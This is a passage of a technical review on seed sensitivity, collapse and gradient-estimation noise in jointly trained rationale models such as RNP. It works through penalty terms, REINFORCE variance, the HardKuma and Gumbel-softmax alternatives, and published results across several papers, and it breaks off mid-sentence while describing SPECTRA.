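# Seed sensitivity and training instability of jointly trained rationale models

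## How a rationale model is trained and what can change between runs

A rationale model is a text classifier that shows which words each prediction is based on. It consists of two neural networks, a generator and a predictor. The generator reads the text and selects a few of its words, called the rationale, and the predictor assigns a label from those words alone. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced the design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, and later papers call the basic version RNP, after that title. Researchers still build on it. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, assembled their model from pretrained language and vision networks.

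The predictor never receives the words left out, so they cannot have contributed to the prediction. This guarantee is the appeal of the design, and Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call it "certification of exclusion" in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*. Methods that score words after an ordinary classifier has read the whole text do not offer this guarantee.

Training a rationale model involves random choices. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and a run is one complete training of a model with one group of settings and one seed. Changing only the seed between runs may change the model's accuracy or the rationale it selects for a given text, or lead it to select all of the text or none of it.

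### From a beer review to a rationale

Lei and colleagues used reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, whose users describe a beer and rate its appearance, smell, palate and taste from 0 to 5 stars. One 61-word review in their paper calls the beer unexpected but delicious, describes "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color with a relatively brilliant finish", mentions limited carbonation, and ends with an aroma of caramel. The reviewer gave 5 stars for look and 4 for smell. A model that predicts the look rating should select the phrase about colour and leave out the caramel aroma.

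The star rating, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is the only supervision during training. People marked what each sentence is about in about 1,000 of the corpus's reviews, but Lei and colleagues kept those reviews for testing.

In a training step on this review, the generator reads all 61 words and outputs a probability of selecting each one. A random draw with those probabilities gives each word a 1 (selected) or a 0 (left out), and this list is the mask. In the simplest version, the draws are independent; a more elaborate generator makes each draw depend on the earlier ones, which helps it select whole phrases. The predictor, which Lei and colleagues call the encoder, then receives only the selected words and outputs a rating. The prediction loss is the squared difference between that rating and the reviewer's. Joint training means adjusting the weights of both networks to reduce this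 loss.

### The objective and its two penalties

So far nothing keeps the rationale short. As Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, point out, the generator could simply select the whole text, and the model would then be an ordinary classifier. Lei and colleagues therefore add two penalties. For a text x with rating y and a mask z, the cost is

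cost(z, x, y) = (predicted rating − y)² + λ1 · Σ z_t + λ2 · Σ |z_t − z_(t−1)|

where z_t is the mask's value for word number t. The λ1 term charges for every selected word. The λ2 term charges for every break, meaning a place where the mask switches from 0 to 1 or back, and so favours connected phrases over scattered words. Because the mask is random, training minimises the expected cost, which is the average over all the masks that the generator might draw, weighted by their probabilities and added up over the training texts:

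minimise Σ_(x,y) E_(z ~ generator(x)) [ cost(z, x, y) ]

The weights λ1 and λ2 look tiny. For the beer reviews Lei and colleagues set λ1 between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and λ2 to twice λ1. But the prediction loss is tiny too: a network that read the full reviews had a mean squared error of about 0.009. Take λ1 = 0.0003. The six-word phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" then costs 0.0018 for length and 0.0012 for its two breaks, 0.003 in all. Six isolated words cost 0.009, as much as the typical prediction error. Selecting the entire review costs 0.018, all of it for length, because a mask of nothing but ones has no breaks. (Neither has a mask of nothing but zeros, so the λ2 term taken alone favours both extremes.)

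Later papers change the penalty on length but generally keep the one on breaks. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, penalize only the excess over a target length. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, penalize any difference from a target, above or below. Dai and Goebel square that difference and drop the penalty on breaks. Bastings and colleagues set targets and let the training procedure adjust the penalty weights. As a result, a value of λ1 means little outside its own paper. For example, Jain and colleagues divide the number of selected words by the length of the text, and they searched for λ1 between 0.01 and 1, far above the values that worked for the beer reviews.

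### Why the mask blocks ordinary backpropagation

Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which calculates how much the training objective would change if each weight changed very slightly. It does this by multiplying derivatives step by step from the output back to the input. This works for the predictor but fails at the sampled mask. Suppose the generator's probability for "ruby" rises from 0.62 to 0.63. For nearly every random draw, the mask value stays the same, so the derivative is zero. For a rare draw, the value jumps from 0 to 1, and the derivative doesn't exist at the jump. The prediction loss therefore gives no usable direction for updating the generator's weights. Neither do the penalties, since they too depend on the generator only through the sampled mask.

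The expected loss varies smoothly with the probabilities, so in principle one could compute its gradient by going through every possible mask. But a 61-word review has 2^61 masks, about 2.3 billion billion. Lei and colleagues instead estimate the gradient from a few sampled masks, and later papers replace the mask with smoother approximations.

Even with a perfect estimate, the two networks would still depend on each other. The predictor learns only from the words the generator passes on, and the generator learns which words are useful only from the predictor's errors. Dai and Goebel call this a "chicken and egg" problem. Lei and colleagues' learning curves for the smell rating fit this description. In the early passes through the data, the generator selects mostly irrelevant words, and its precision rises only after some exploration.

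### What a seed fixes and what hyperparameters set

The seed of a rationale model fixes at least four things:

- the starting values of those weights that do not come from a pretrained network;
- the order in which the training texts arrive;
- which units dropout switches off at each step (dropout disables random parts of a network during training, to prevent overfitting);
- the random draws that turn the generator's probabilities into masks.

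An ordinary text classifier shares the first three sources of randomness. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, list the same three for their fine-tuned pretrained language models, where only the small classification layer on top starts from random values. Only rationale models also have random mask draws. These draws stop affecting the rationale after training, at least when the model then uses the most likely value for each word, as Bastings and colleagues do. Such a model always gives the same rationale for the same review, so any variation must come from training.

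These sources of chance may not matter equally. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) varied one source at a time, with 100 networks for each condition. Different starting weights often produced more disagreement between the networks' predictions than different data order or dropout did. On tabular data, different starting weights also generally gave the lowest agreement about which inputs were important. The networks classified tables and images and had no masks to sample, so the result is at best a hint about which source to examine first in a rationale model.

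Hyperparameters are the settings that a person chooses before the run, such as λ1 and λ2, the target length, the learning rate, the batch size, the dropout rate and the number of passes through the data. Changing λ1, λ2 or the target length changes which mask minimizes the objective, so two runs that differ in λ1 ought to select somewhat different words even if both train perfectly. Two runs that differ only in seed have the same objective and the same best solution or solutions, so if they select different words, training did not settle on a single solution. Jain and colleagues vary hyperparameters and seeds separately. They search over 20 settings of λ1 and λ2 for the model of Lei and colleagues, and they compare five seeds within a fixed setting.

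### Three kinds of instability

The most extreme failure is collapse, in which a run ends by selecting all of the text or none of it. Jain and colleagues saw both outcomes with the original model and with that of Bastings and colleagues. Accuracy does not reliably reveal collapse. A predictor that receives no words can only guess the most common label, which is easy to notice, but one that receives every word is a normal classifier and may well be accurate. Evaluation can also hide a collapse. To compare methods on equal terms, Jain and colleagues trimmed every selection to a fixed length before classification, so a run that had selected everything would still be scored as if it had produced a short rationale.

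Even among runs that do not collapse, one seed may give a more accurate predictor than another, or a rationale closer to what people would mark. This variation in scores is the kind papers usually report, as a range or standard deviation across runs.

Two runs can also get the same score while selecting different words. On the beer review, one run might select the phrase about colour and another "a relatively brilliant finish", and both might predict five stars. A table of average scores would not show this difference. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) makes a similar distinction for fine-tuned language models, between how much a score varies across seeds and how consistently the models make the same prediction for the same input. For rationales, the individual words selected in each run must also be compared.

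Two runs with equal accuracy may also predict different labels for a given text, in which case different rationales are unsurprising. Apicella and colleagues therefore treat disagreement about the label and disagreement about the evidence for a shared label as separate quantities. Loncour and colleagues compare explanations only on texts for which all of their models predict the same label. The same precaution makes sense for rationale models.

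### Rationale F1 and between-run overlap

Rationale F1 compares the selected words with words that human annotators marked. Precision is the share of selected words that the annotators also marked, recall is the share of marked words that the model selected, and F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an annotator marks the whole 22-word sentence about the beer's look, and the model selects only the six words about its colour. Precision is 1, recall is 6/22 (0.27), and F1 is 0.43. The rationale is sensible but scores low because the annotator marked the full sentence. In *ERASER*, a benchmark of texts with human rationales, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) warn of the opposite problem as well, that annotators often mark enough words to justify the label but not all the evidence. A model can then lose precision for selecting good evidence that nobody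 marked.

Dai and Goebel object to treating agreement with people as an objective measure. Their example is a model that predicts cancer from the name of the hospital on a radiology report because its training data is biased. The hospital's name would score zero against a doctor's annotations, even though it accurately shows the user what the model relied on. Rationale F1 is best read as a measure of agreement with annotators.

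Between-run overlap leaves the annotators out and compares two runs with each other. It is the Jaccard index of their selections A and B on the same text, the number of words in both divided by the number of words in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The index is 1 for identical selections and 0 for selections with no words in common. If one run selects the six words about colour and another selects the eight words from "ruby" to "finish", they share three of the eleven distinct words selected, so the index is 0.27. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, used the index to compare the top-scoring quarter of the words from two classifiers that differed only in their initial weights. For more than two runs, one can average the index over all pairs, as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*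 (2022) does with ten seeds (45 pairs).

An overlap figure should be reported with the level expected by chance. Two random selections of 20 words from a 100-word text share 4 words on average and cover 36 in total, so their index is about 0.11. In general, two random selections that each contain a share p of the text have an index of about p/(2 − p), which is 0.05 for a tenth of the words and 0.33 for half of them. Two runs that have both collapsed to selecting the full text have an index of 1.

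Two runs can have the same F1 against human annotations but select entirely different words. Suppose annotators have marked 20 words in a 100-word text, and each run selects 20 words, 10 of which are marked. Precision and recall are both 10/20, so each run has an F1 of 0.5. If one run selects ten of the marked words and the other selects the remaining ten, and each selects a different ten of the 80 unmarked words, the runs have no selected words in common. They could also select the same 20 words or share only some of them, so an F1 of 0.5 is compatible with any overlap from 0 to 1.

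Higher scores leave less room. With 20 marked words, two runs that each find more than ten of them must share some:

| F1 of both runs | Marked words in each selection | Fewest words in common | Lowest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 12 | 4 | 0.11 |
| 0.75 | 15 | 10 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 18 | 16 | 0.67 |

At an F1 of 0.6, the guaranteed overlap is still no greater than that of two random selections. A small spread in F1 across seeds is therefore weak evidence that the models selected the same words, unless F1 is high. Accuracy is even weaker evidence. Dai and Goebel trained each of their models with ten seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation of the accuracy and of the share of the input selected. Those figures would show a collapse or a wide spread of scores, but not whether the ten generators selected the same words.

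## How much results vary across seeds and settings

Jain and colleagues trained each of several rationale models with different seeds and reported its lowest and highest scores. Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, ran a similar comparison with smaller networks and got much narrower ranges for some of the same models, so the size of the seed effect depends on more than the model.

### Five seeds on five datasets

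Jain and colleagues used five English text datasets. SST contains single sentences from film reviews, averaging 17 words, and Movies contains full-length film reviews. AGNews contains short news items on four topics. Evidence Inference contains abstracts of medical trials, labeled with the effect of a treatment on an outcome. MultiRC pairs a passage with a question and a proposed answer, which is true or false. The networks build on BERT, a pretrained language model, or a closely related model.

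They trimmed the selections to between 10 and 30 percent of the text, depending on the dataset, and kept either the best-scoring unbroken span or the best-scoring individual words. The score is macro F1, which is an F1 score for each label, averaged over the labels. (Unlike rationale F1, it measures the predictions.)

The table gives the average and, in brackets, the lowest and highest run, with rationales trimmed to a span:

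| Model | SST | AGNews | Evidence Inference | Movies | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | .71 (.49–.83) | .87 (.85–.89) | .53 (.45–.56) | .83 (.80–.92) | .62 (.62–.64) |
| Bastings and colleagues | .60 (.58–.62) | .77 (.18–.78) | .45 (.40–.49) | no result | .41 (.30–.50) |
| Two parts trained separately | .81 (.80–.82) | .88 (.88–.89) | .68 (.59–.73) | .93 (.90–.94) | .63 (.60–.62) |
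| Classifier reading the full text | .90 (.89–.90) | .94 (.94–.94) | .73 (.73–.78) | .95 (.93–.97) | .68 (.68–.69) |

Lei and colleagues' model varied most on SST, from .49 to .83. Random guessing between two equally common labels gives about .50, so the worst run had learned nothing useful. With individual words instead of spans, the five runs ranged from .47 to .84 and averaged .74. The middle three runs therefore averaged about .80, which means that one run failed and four did reasonably well, rather than all five being spread evenly over the range. On AGNews and MultiRC, the model varied by only .04 and .02.

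The separately trained alternative scored between .80 and .82 on SST. On Evidence Inference, its scores were much higher than the joint model's but varied more, from .59 to .73 compared with .45 to .56. With individual words, separate training varied less, from .64 to .70 compared with .38 to .53 for joint training. Some of the spread on Evidence Inference and Movies probably comes from their small test sets, which have only 720 abstracts and 199 reviews, respectively. With so few examples, two equally good models could differ by a point or two by luck.

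### What the search for settings found

Those ranges are for Lei and colleagues' model after tuning. Jain and colleagues ran a 20-trial search, drawing λ1 from a logarithmic scale and choosing λ2 from 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. They kept the combination with the best label F1 on held-out data, and ran a new search for each target rationale length.

For three of the datasets, they plotted each trial's label score against the average length of its rationales. They write that "in many cases" the search did not reach the desired length, because the model collapsed. They do not count these cases, so the experiment gives no failure rate. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) also describes this collapse in rationale models, with "the extractor often collapsing to all-0 or all-1 output", but it cites earlier papers rather than reporting its own count.

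Choosing settings by label F1 can favour a model that selects everything. When Guerreiro and Martins stopped training the model of Bastings and colleagues at the best validation score, the result often selected almost all of the text, so they trained for the full number of passes instead. A search that tries each combination of settings only once may also favour a setting that had a lucky seed over a better setting, and a seed effect as large as the one on SST could easily hide the effect of λ1.

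### Trimming, tuning and misprints

Trimming may have widened the ranges. When a run has collapsed to selecting everything, its generator gives every word a probability close to 1, so tiny differences between those probabilities determine which fifth of the text is kept. The predictor then receives fragments, although it was trained only on full texts. Two such runs could have the same accuracy before trimming and very different accuracies after it.

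This can't be the full explanation for SST. Guerreiro and Martins trimmed the model of Lei and colleagues in the same way, also with five seeds, and got .68 to .75 with spans and .71 to .80 with individual words. Those ranges are less than a quarter as wide as the earlier ones. They used small recurrent networks with 1.8 million trainable parameters and did their own tuning, so either the encoder or the settings could explain the difference. They did get bad runs on hotel reviews trimmed to spans, where scores ranged from .34 to .72. A predictor that gives every review the same label gets about .33.

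The two papers' results differ even more for the model of Bastings and colleagues. Jain and colleagues took the settings from the original code and trimmed the selections. Guerreiro and Martins tuned the settings carefully and left the selections as the model made them, a choice that they call critical for good performance. On SST, Jain and colleagues got scores of .58 to .62, while Guerreiro and Martins got .80 to .81 with weaker networks (.83 on full texts, against .90 for Jain and colleagues' BERT). The gap of about .20 between the papers is several times wider than either paper's range across seeds.

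The most dramatic range of all, .18 to .78 for this model on AGNews, does not fit its own average. Suppose that one of five runs scored .18 and the other four all scored .78. The mean would be

(0.18 + 4 × 0.78) / 5 = 0.66

but the published mean is .77. Rounding barely helps. With a single run at .18 and all the others at the maximum, it would take about 30 runs to bring the mean up to .77. The version with individual words has the same problem: a mean of .72 with a range from .19 to .80, where five runs allow at most .68. Jain and colleagues do not give the number of runs for this model, but 30 seems unlikely, and fewer than five would make the mismatch worse.

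The table's caption calls the figures means, but medians would fit both entries. If they are medians, at least three of five runs scored .77 or .78 and at least one failed. The separately trained model's entry for MultiRC can't be a mean or a median, because .63 is above the highest run of .62, so at least one number in the table must be a misprint. The AGNews entry is decent evidence that a run failed, since .18 is no better than guessing among four equally common topics, but it is poor evidence of how often runs fail.

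Guerreiro and Martins make a similar error. For the model of Bastings and colleagues, they list an average of .90 and a range of .87 to .88 on AGNews, and an average of .87 and a range of .90 to .91 on IMDB film reviews. Neither average falls within its range, but swapping the two averages would make both entries possible. Whether the averages or the ranges need swapping, the runs on each dataset lie within .01 of each other.

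Some of this model's seeds still collapsed to empty rationales. On beer reviews, one of the five runs selected an average of 0 percent of the text, after rounding. Rationale F1 ranged from .00 to .90, but the squared error of the predicted ratings stayed between .016 and .020. A network reading the full reviews averaged .019, so someone looking only at prediction error would not have noticed the collapse.

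### Rationale F1 on beer and hotel reviews

More recent papers usually report rationale F1 with a standard deviation. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information*, trained the RNP baseline on three beer datasets and three hotel datasets, each covering one aspect of the product. They used recurrent networks, tuned the baseline by hand and aimed for rationales of about 15 percent of the text. Each result is an average over five runs, with seeds 1 to 5.

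Five runs give a rather uncertain average. If the scores follow a roughly normal distribution, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true mean is

mean ± 2.78 · s / √5 = mean ± 1.24 · s

where s is the standard deviation across runs. To compare two methods with five runs each and the same spread, the difference between their averages has to exceed 2.31 · s · √(2/5), or about 1.46 · s, before it counts as established at the usual 5 percent level. The last two columns apply these formulas to the published RNP figures (F1 times 100):

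| Dataset | Label accuracy (s) | Rationale F1 (s) | 95% interval for mean F1 | Smallest difference in F1 that five runs each can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, aroma | 81.7 (2.4) | 65.8 (10.4) | 52.9 to 78.7 | 15.2 |
| Beer, palate | 75.0 (3.5) | 51.2 (4.0) | 46.2 to 56.2 | 5.8 |
| Beer, appearance | 78.2 (3.3) | 66.5 (2.1) | 63.9 to 69.1 | 3.1 |
| Hotel, location | 97.6 (0.4) | 52.6 (1.9) | 50.2 to 55.0 | 2.8 |
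| Hotel, service | 96.5 (1.5) | 46.8 (1.4) | 45.1 to 48.5 | 2.0 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 97.2 (1.6) | 35.6 (0.8) | 34.6 to 36.6 | 1.2 |

Aroma and appearance have nearly the same mean rationale F1, but the standard deviation for aroma is five times as large, even though the texts come from the same website and the model, code and seeds are the same. Instability therefore depends heavily on the dataset, and no single figure can describe RNP's seed sensitivity. Nor can it be inferred from how much label accuracy varies. Accuracy varied less on aroma than on appearance, and among the three hotel datasets it varied most on cleanliness, where rationale F1 varied least.

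A five-point improvement would be convincing evidence of a better method on appearance but very weak evidence on aroma, where scores vary much more between runs. Liu and colleagues' training method beats RNP by 5.5 points on appearance and 4.2 on aroma. Given the spread of both methods' scores, the 95 percent interval for the gain is about 3 to 8 points on appearance and −9 to 17 on aroma. It would take nearly 70 runs of each method to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true five-point gain on aroma, if both vary as much as RNP does.

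The standard deviations are rough estimates. Under the same assumption of normal scores, an observed 10.4 from five runs is compatible with a true value from 6 to 30, and an observed 2.1 with one from 1.3 to 6. In a test of equal variances, aroma and appearance still differ significantly (p is about 0.01), but aroma and palate do not.

The bigger weakness is the assumption that scores are normally distributed. When four runs succeed and one fails, as seems to have happened on SST, the mean describes none of the runs, and an interval around it is of little use. The failure rate matters more in that case, but five runs are far too few to estimate it well. A model that fails in one run out of five on average would show no failures in a third of five-seed experiments and half of three-seed experiments. Five good runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45 percent, so the small spreads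 on the hotel datasets do not rule out occasional collapse.

Differences between set-ups can be much larger than any of these spreads. Liu and colleagues also quote another group's result for RNP with BERT on the appearance dataset, where rationales of 10 percent gave an F1 of 25.2, with a standard deviation of 1.7. The recurrent version scored 66.5. The shorter rationales explain part of the gap, since annotators marked 18.5 percent of the words, and a perfect selection of 10 percent could reach only about 70. But the BERT version scored far below even that limit, and its small standard deviation means that it did so consistently.

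### Whether two runs select the same words

None of these figures measures how much the rationales from different runs overlap. No such measurements appear to have been published for jointly trained generator-predictor models, although every five-seed experiment produces five sets of rationales for the same test texts, which is enough to calculate the overlap. Recent work measures related things. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) compares three seeds by their agreement on labels. Liu and colleagues compare masks, but between consecutive training steps of one run. After about 100 passes through the beer data, the two masks differed by only about 4 percent, so a run does settle on its choice of words, though another seed might settle on different ones.

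The claim that retraining produces wildly different rationales therefore rests mostly on indirect evidence. Some of that evidence is fairly strong, because differences in scores between runs limit how much their rationales can overlap. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, trained a BERT model to select one sentence of a document and classify from that sentence, with only the labels as supervision. The model is related to RNP but uses one network for both steps. On MultiRC, three seeds gave rationale precisions of 53.1, 50.7 and 0.0 percent. For 53 percent of the questions, the first run selected a sentence that annotators had marked. The third run never did, so the two runs must have selected different sentences for at least those questions.

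The failed run still scored well above the label F1 of 36.3 that comes from always predicting the most common label. The three seeds averaged 65.2 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so no run can have scored much below 60. Glockner and colleagues suspect that an unlucky initialization lets the model rely on arbitrary features. For a later analysis, they trained a model with a new seed and kept the best three. They disclose this, but if a paper doesn't mention replacing failed seeds, readers can't tell whether it happened.

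On FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia, the same design gave much steadier results, with a rationale F1 of 79.7 and a standard deviation of 4.3. Glockner and colleagues also compared the sentences selected by two models on this dataset, one trained only on labels and the other also on human rationales. The models agreed on the label for 93.8 percent of the claims, and in 86 percent of those cases they selected the same sentence. This agreement is high for two models that differ in more than their seed, but one sentence is usually enough to decide the label in this task.

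For RNP, the limits are looser. On the aroma dataset, the model selects about 15 percent of the text, and about the same share is marked. Two runs with an F1 near the average of 66 must therefore have at least a third of the marked words in common, so their overlap is .19 or more. A standard deviation of 10.4 over five runs also implies that the best and worst runs were at least 19 points apart, so the average overlap between those two can't be much above .8. The scores are consistent with any overlap between these limits. On hotel cleanliness, which had the steadiest score, each run found only about 49 percent of the marked words, so two runs could in principle have no overlap at all.

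Large differences between seeds are at least plausible, because they occur in other kinds of explanation. In an example from Zafar and colleagues, two classifiers that differed only in their initial weights both labelled a film-review sentence positive. The six most important word pieces for one classifier included "substance", "coloring" and "movie", while those for the other included "heart" and "suspense". The two sets shared only "at" and "yarn", an overlap of .20, compared with about .14 expected by chance. For another sentence, the two sets were identical. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) also describes variation across seeds in black-box explanation methods, and suggests that models with different seeds may follow completely different optimization paths. A rationale model, however, has to predict from the text it selects, which could make its selection more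 or less consistent across seeds.

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) comes closer because it examines rationale models themselves, but it changes the text and keeps the trained model fixed. Replacing a word without changing the predicted label changed the rationale about 30 percent of the time. In one of the two models, over 70 percent of those changes were at a word other than the replaced one. If such a small change to the input can change the selection, a new seed may well change it too, though nobody tested that.

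By contrast, *Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning* (2022) measured agreement across seeds directly and found it to be high. Its model explains each prediction with a short logical rule, and the paper compares the rules from five seeds on Yelp reviews. On average, the runs shared 90 percent of the rules' components, and 71 percent of the explanations were identical. The paper attributes this agreement to scoring every candidate rule by the same measure, which is how accurately the rule predicts labels across the entire training set. RNP has no such common measure, since its generator relies on a predictor that is still learning and that differs from run to run.

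## The view that noisy gradients and length penalties cause the instability

RNP's generator learns from sampled masks, and the oldest explanation of its instability is that this makes learning too noisy. Lei and colleagues suggested in 2016 that reducing the variance of the gradient estimate could make training more stable, and that constraining the generator would leave fewer possible rationales to explore. Bastings and colleagues designed their model to avoid the estimator. Jain and colleagues blame the estimator most directly, calling it high in variance and particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they gave up joint training to avoid it.

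If this view is right, nothing is wrong with the objective, and a better optimizer would reach a good solution from almost any seed. The circumstantial evidence for it is decent. On SST, the rationale model's scores varied widely between seeds, while those of an ordinary text classifier, which has no sampled masks, hardly varied. Jain and colleagues also complain about the penalties on length and breaks, whose weights take an extensive search to set. Noise can send two runs in different directions, but the penalties are needed to explain why a run would end up selecting everything or nothing.

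### How REINFORCE estimates a gradient

The estimator that Lei and colleagues use is a version of REINFORCE, an algorithm from reinforcement learning. Write p(z) for the generator's probability of drawing the mask z, and ∇ for the derivative with respect to the generator's weights. Since ∇log p(z) = ∇p(z) / p(z), the gradient of the expected cost is

∇E[cost(z)] = Σ_z cost(z) · ∇p(z) = Σ_z p(z) · cost(z) · ∇log p(z) = E[ cost(z) · ∇log p(z) ]

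The last expression is an average over masks, so a few sampled masks can estimate it. The cost enters only as a number, and nobody has to differentiate through the mask. (The predictor doesn't need this trick. For any given mask, ordinary backpropagation supplies its gradient.)

Take a text of a single word, which the generator selects with probability p = 0.5. The loss is 0.2 if the predictor receives the word and 1.0 if it doesn't. The expected loss is 0.2p + 1.0(1 − p) = 1 − 0.8p, so its derivative with respect to p is −0.8, and training should raise p. REINFORCE gets this answer only on average:

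| Draw | Loss | Derivative of log-probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word selected | 0.2 | 1/0.5 = 2 | 0.4 |
| Word left out | 1.0 | −1/0.5 = −2 | −2.0 |

The two estimates have the correct mean, −0.8, but their standard deviation is 1.2. Half of the time, the generator selects the useful word and the predictor does well, but the estimate has the wrong sign and the update makes the word less likely. This happens because every loss is positive, so REINFORCE lowers the probability of whatever the generator draws. It learns only because it lowers the probability of bad draws by more than that of good ones. Reducing the standard deviation to a tenth of the mean would require averaging 225 draws.

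A simple remedy is to subtract a constant, called a baseline, from the loss. The average of ∇log p(z) is zero, so the subtraction doesn't change the mean of the estimate. With a baseline of 0.6, the two estimates become (0.2 − 0.6) · 2 = −0.8 and (1.0 − 0.6) · (−2) = −0.8, so the variance is zero. *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024) treats baselines as a type of control variate, a zero-mean term that cancels noise because it is correlated with that noise, and proposes learning the baseline during training.

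### Many words and one loss

The remedy works this well only because the text has one word. Suppose that only "ruby" matters in the 61-word beer review, that the two losses are the same as before, and that the generator selects each word with probability 0.5. With a baseline of 0.6, the estimate for "ruby" is always −0.8. The other 60 words share the same loss, so each gets −0.8 if it was selected or left out together with "ruby", and +0.8 otherwise. After one update, the selection probabilities of about 30 irrelevant words have risen as much as that of "ruby".

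This does average out. Over 100 small updates, "ruby" receives a total push of about 80, and a typical useless word about 8 in one direction or the other. The problem is worse when many words matter a little. If each of the 61 words changes the loss by the same small amount a, independently of the others, the estimate for any one word has a mean of a and a standard deviation of a · √60, or about 7.7a, even with the best constant baseline. Making the noise as small as the signal would take 60 masks per text. *Discrete Variational Autoencoders* (2016) likewise says that, in neural networks with discrete hidden variables, a baseline reduces the variance only somewhat and the estimate needs at least as many samples as there are variables. Lei and colleagues' reviews average 145 words, and they sample only "a few" masks for each.

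The generator uses the same weights for every word and every review, so a large batch removes some of the gradient noise. Bastings and colleagues used batches of 256 for the beer reviews but only 25 for SST.

### How the penalties can decide the outcome

Early in training the predictor has learned very little, so its loss hardly depends on which words it receives. The penalties need no learning, so they apply at full strength from the first step, and they push in a similar direction on every text.

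How hard they push on a word depends on its neighbours. Suppose that the draws are independent and that the generator selects each of the word's two neighbours with probability q. The derivative of the expected penalty with respect to the word's own probability is then

λ1 + 2 · λ2 · (1 − 2q)

The first term is the charge for length. The second comes from the breaks: next to unselected neighbours, selecting the word creates breaks, and between selected neighbours it removes them. The result is a threshold. A word gains probability only if selecting it lowers the prediction loss by more than this amount. The table gives the threshold for λ1 = 0.0003, with λ2 at the usual twice λ1 and at double that:

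| Probability of selecting each neighbour | Threshold, λ2 = 0.0006 | Threshold, λ2 = 0.0012 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00138 | 0.00246 |
| 0.20 | 0.00102 | 0.00174 |
| 0.50 | 0.00030 | 0.00030 |
| 0.80 | −0.00042 | −0.00114 |
| 0.95 | −0.00078 | −0.00186 |

If "ruby" would lower the squared error by 0.0008 at this stage, it gains probability when its neighbours are at 0.5 but loses probability when they have drifted down to 0.2, although it is just as useful. When the neighbours are at 0.8, even a useless word gains probability, because the threshold is negative. The continuity penalty therefore amplifies whatever drift has begun. If all words have the same probability, the tipping point is 1/2 + λ1/(4 · λ2), which is 0.625 for the usual weights. The penalties alone would empty the rationale below this point and fill it above. Initial weights and noisy early updates both depend on the seed,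 and either could put a run on either side of the tipping point.

Collapse is also hard to reverse. The generator's probabilities usually come from a sigmoid function, whose slope is p(1 − p). The slope is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.01, where training barely changes the generator's weights. A word with a probability of 0.01 also appears in about one mask out of a hundred, so the predictor has little chance to learn what it means.

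Brinner and Zarrieß (2024) describe experience that fits this view in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*. They write that strong regularization often overpowers the weak signal from REINFORCE. They found the continuity penalty ineffective for getting longer phrases, because increasing its strength "quickly leads to degenerate solutions" in which the model selects all or none of the words. They mention this in passing and don't report penalty weights or the number of failed runs.

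The collapses in Jain and colleagues' runs suggest the same cause. Their length penalty applies only above a target length, yet some runs ended up selecting no words at all. Below the target, the penalty on breaks was the only one that could still push the model toward an empty rationale.

### What the replacements remove

A popular replacement for REINFORCE, Gumbel-softmax, makes the mask a smooth function of the generator's probability. It first draws a random number u between 0 and 1, and then calculates the mask value

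z = sigmoid( [ log(p/(1 − p)) + log(u/(1 − u)) ] / τ )

where τ is a setting called the temperature. With u = 0.45 and τ = 0.5, raising the probability of "ruby" from 0.62 to 0.63 raises its mask value from 0.64 to 0.66. Backpropagation now works, and the estimate has much less sampling variance. The price is that the predictor trains on partly selected words. Tucker, Mnih and colleagues (2017), in *REBAR*, describe such gradients as low in variance but biased, and combine them with REINFORCE to remove the bias. The trade-off is still a research topic. Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, start from a recent estimator that reduces bias at the cost of high variance and propose two versions with less variance, though they test them on variational autoencoders and not on rationale models.

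Bastings and colleagues wanted masks that can be exactly 0 or 1 and still have usable derivatives. Their HardKuma gate samples a number from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which is smooth between 0 and 1, stretches the range to −0.1 to 1.1, and then sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With both of the distribution's shape parameters at 0.5, the gate gives exactly 0 about 16 percent of the time, exactly 1 about 21 percent, and a fraction otherwise.

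The expected number of selected words then has an exact formula, so the length penalty can be computed without sampling. Training raises the penalty weight while the model selects more words than the target and lowers it while the model selects fewer. This removes much of the penalty tuning, but Bastings and colleagues still chose the weight of the continuity penalty for the beer reviews from four values.

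Their results give the optimizer view some of its best support. With 7 percent of the text selected, 89.8 percent of the words selected for the palate rating were in sentences about palate, compared with 80.5 percent for their version of Lei and colleagues' model. When they tried the target-length method on that older model, it became unstable, for example by selecting all words. Automatic length control apparently doesn't help much if the gradients are poor. However, they don't report how the precision figures vary across seeds, so the figures show that the rationales are better but not that they are more stable.

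The most radical replacement is to stop sampling masks. Sparsemax, a form of attention, turns the generator's scores into weights that add up to 1, and many of the weights are exactly 0. Scores of 1.0, 0.6 and −0.5, for instance, become weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The gradients are exact, but nothing controls how many words get a weight above zero. SPECTRA, the model of Guerreiro and Martins, adds that control. Given a score s_t for each word, it finds the mask values between 0 and 1 that

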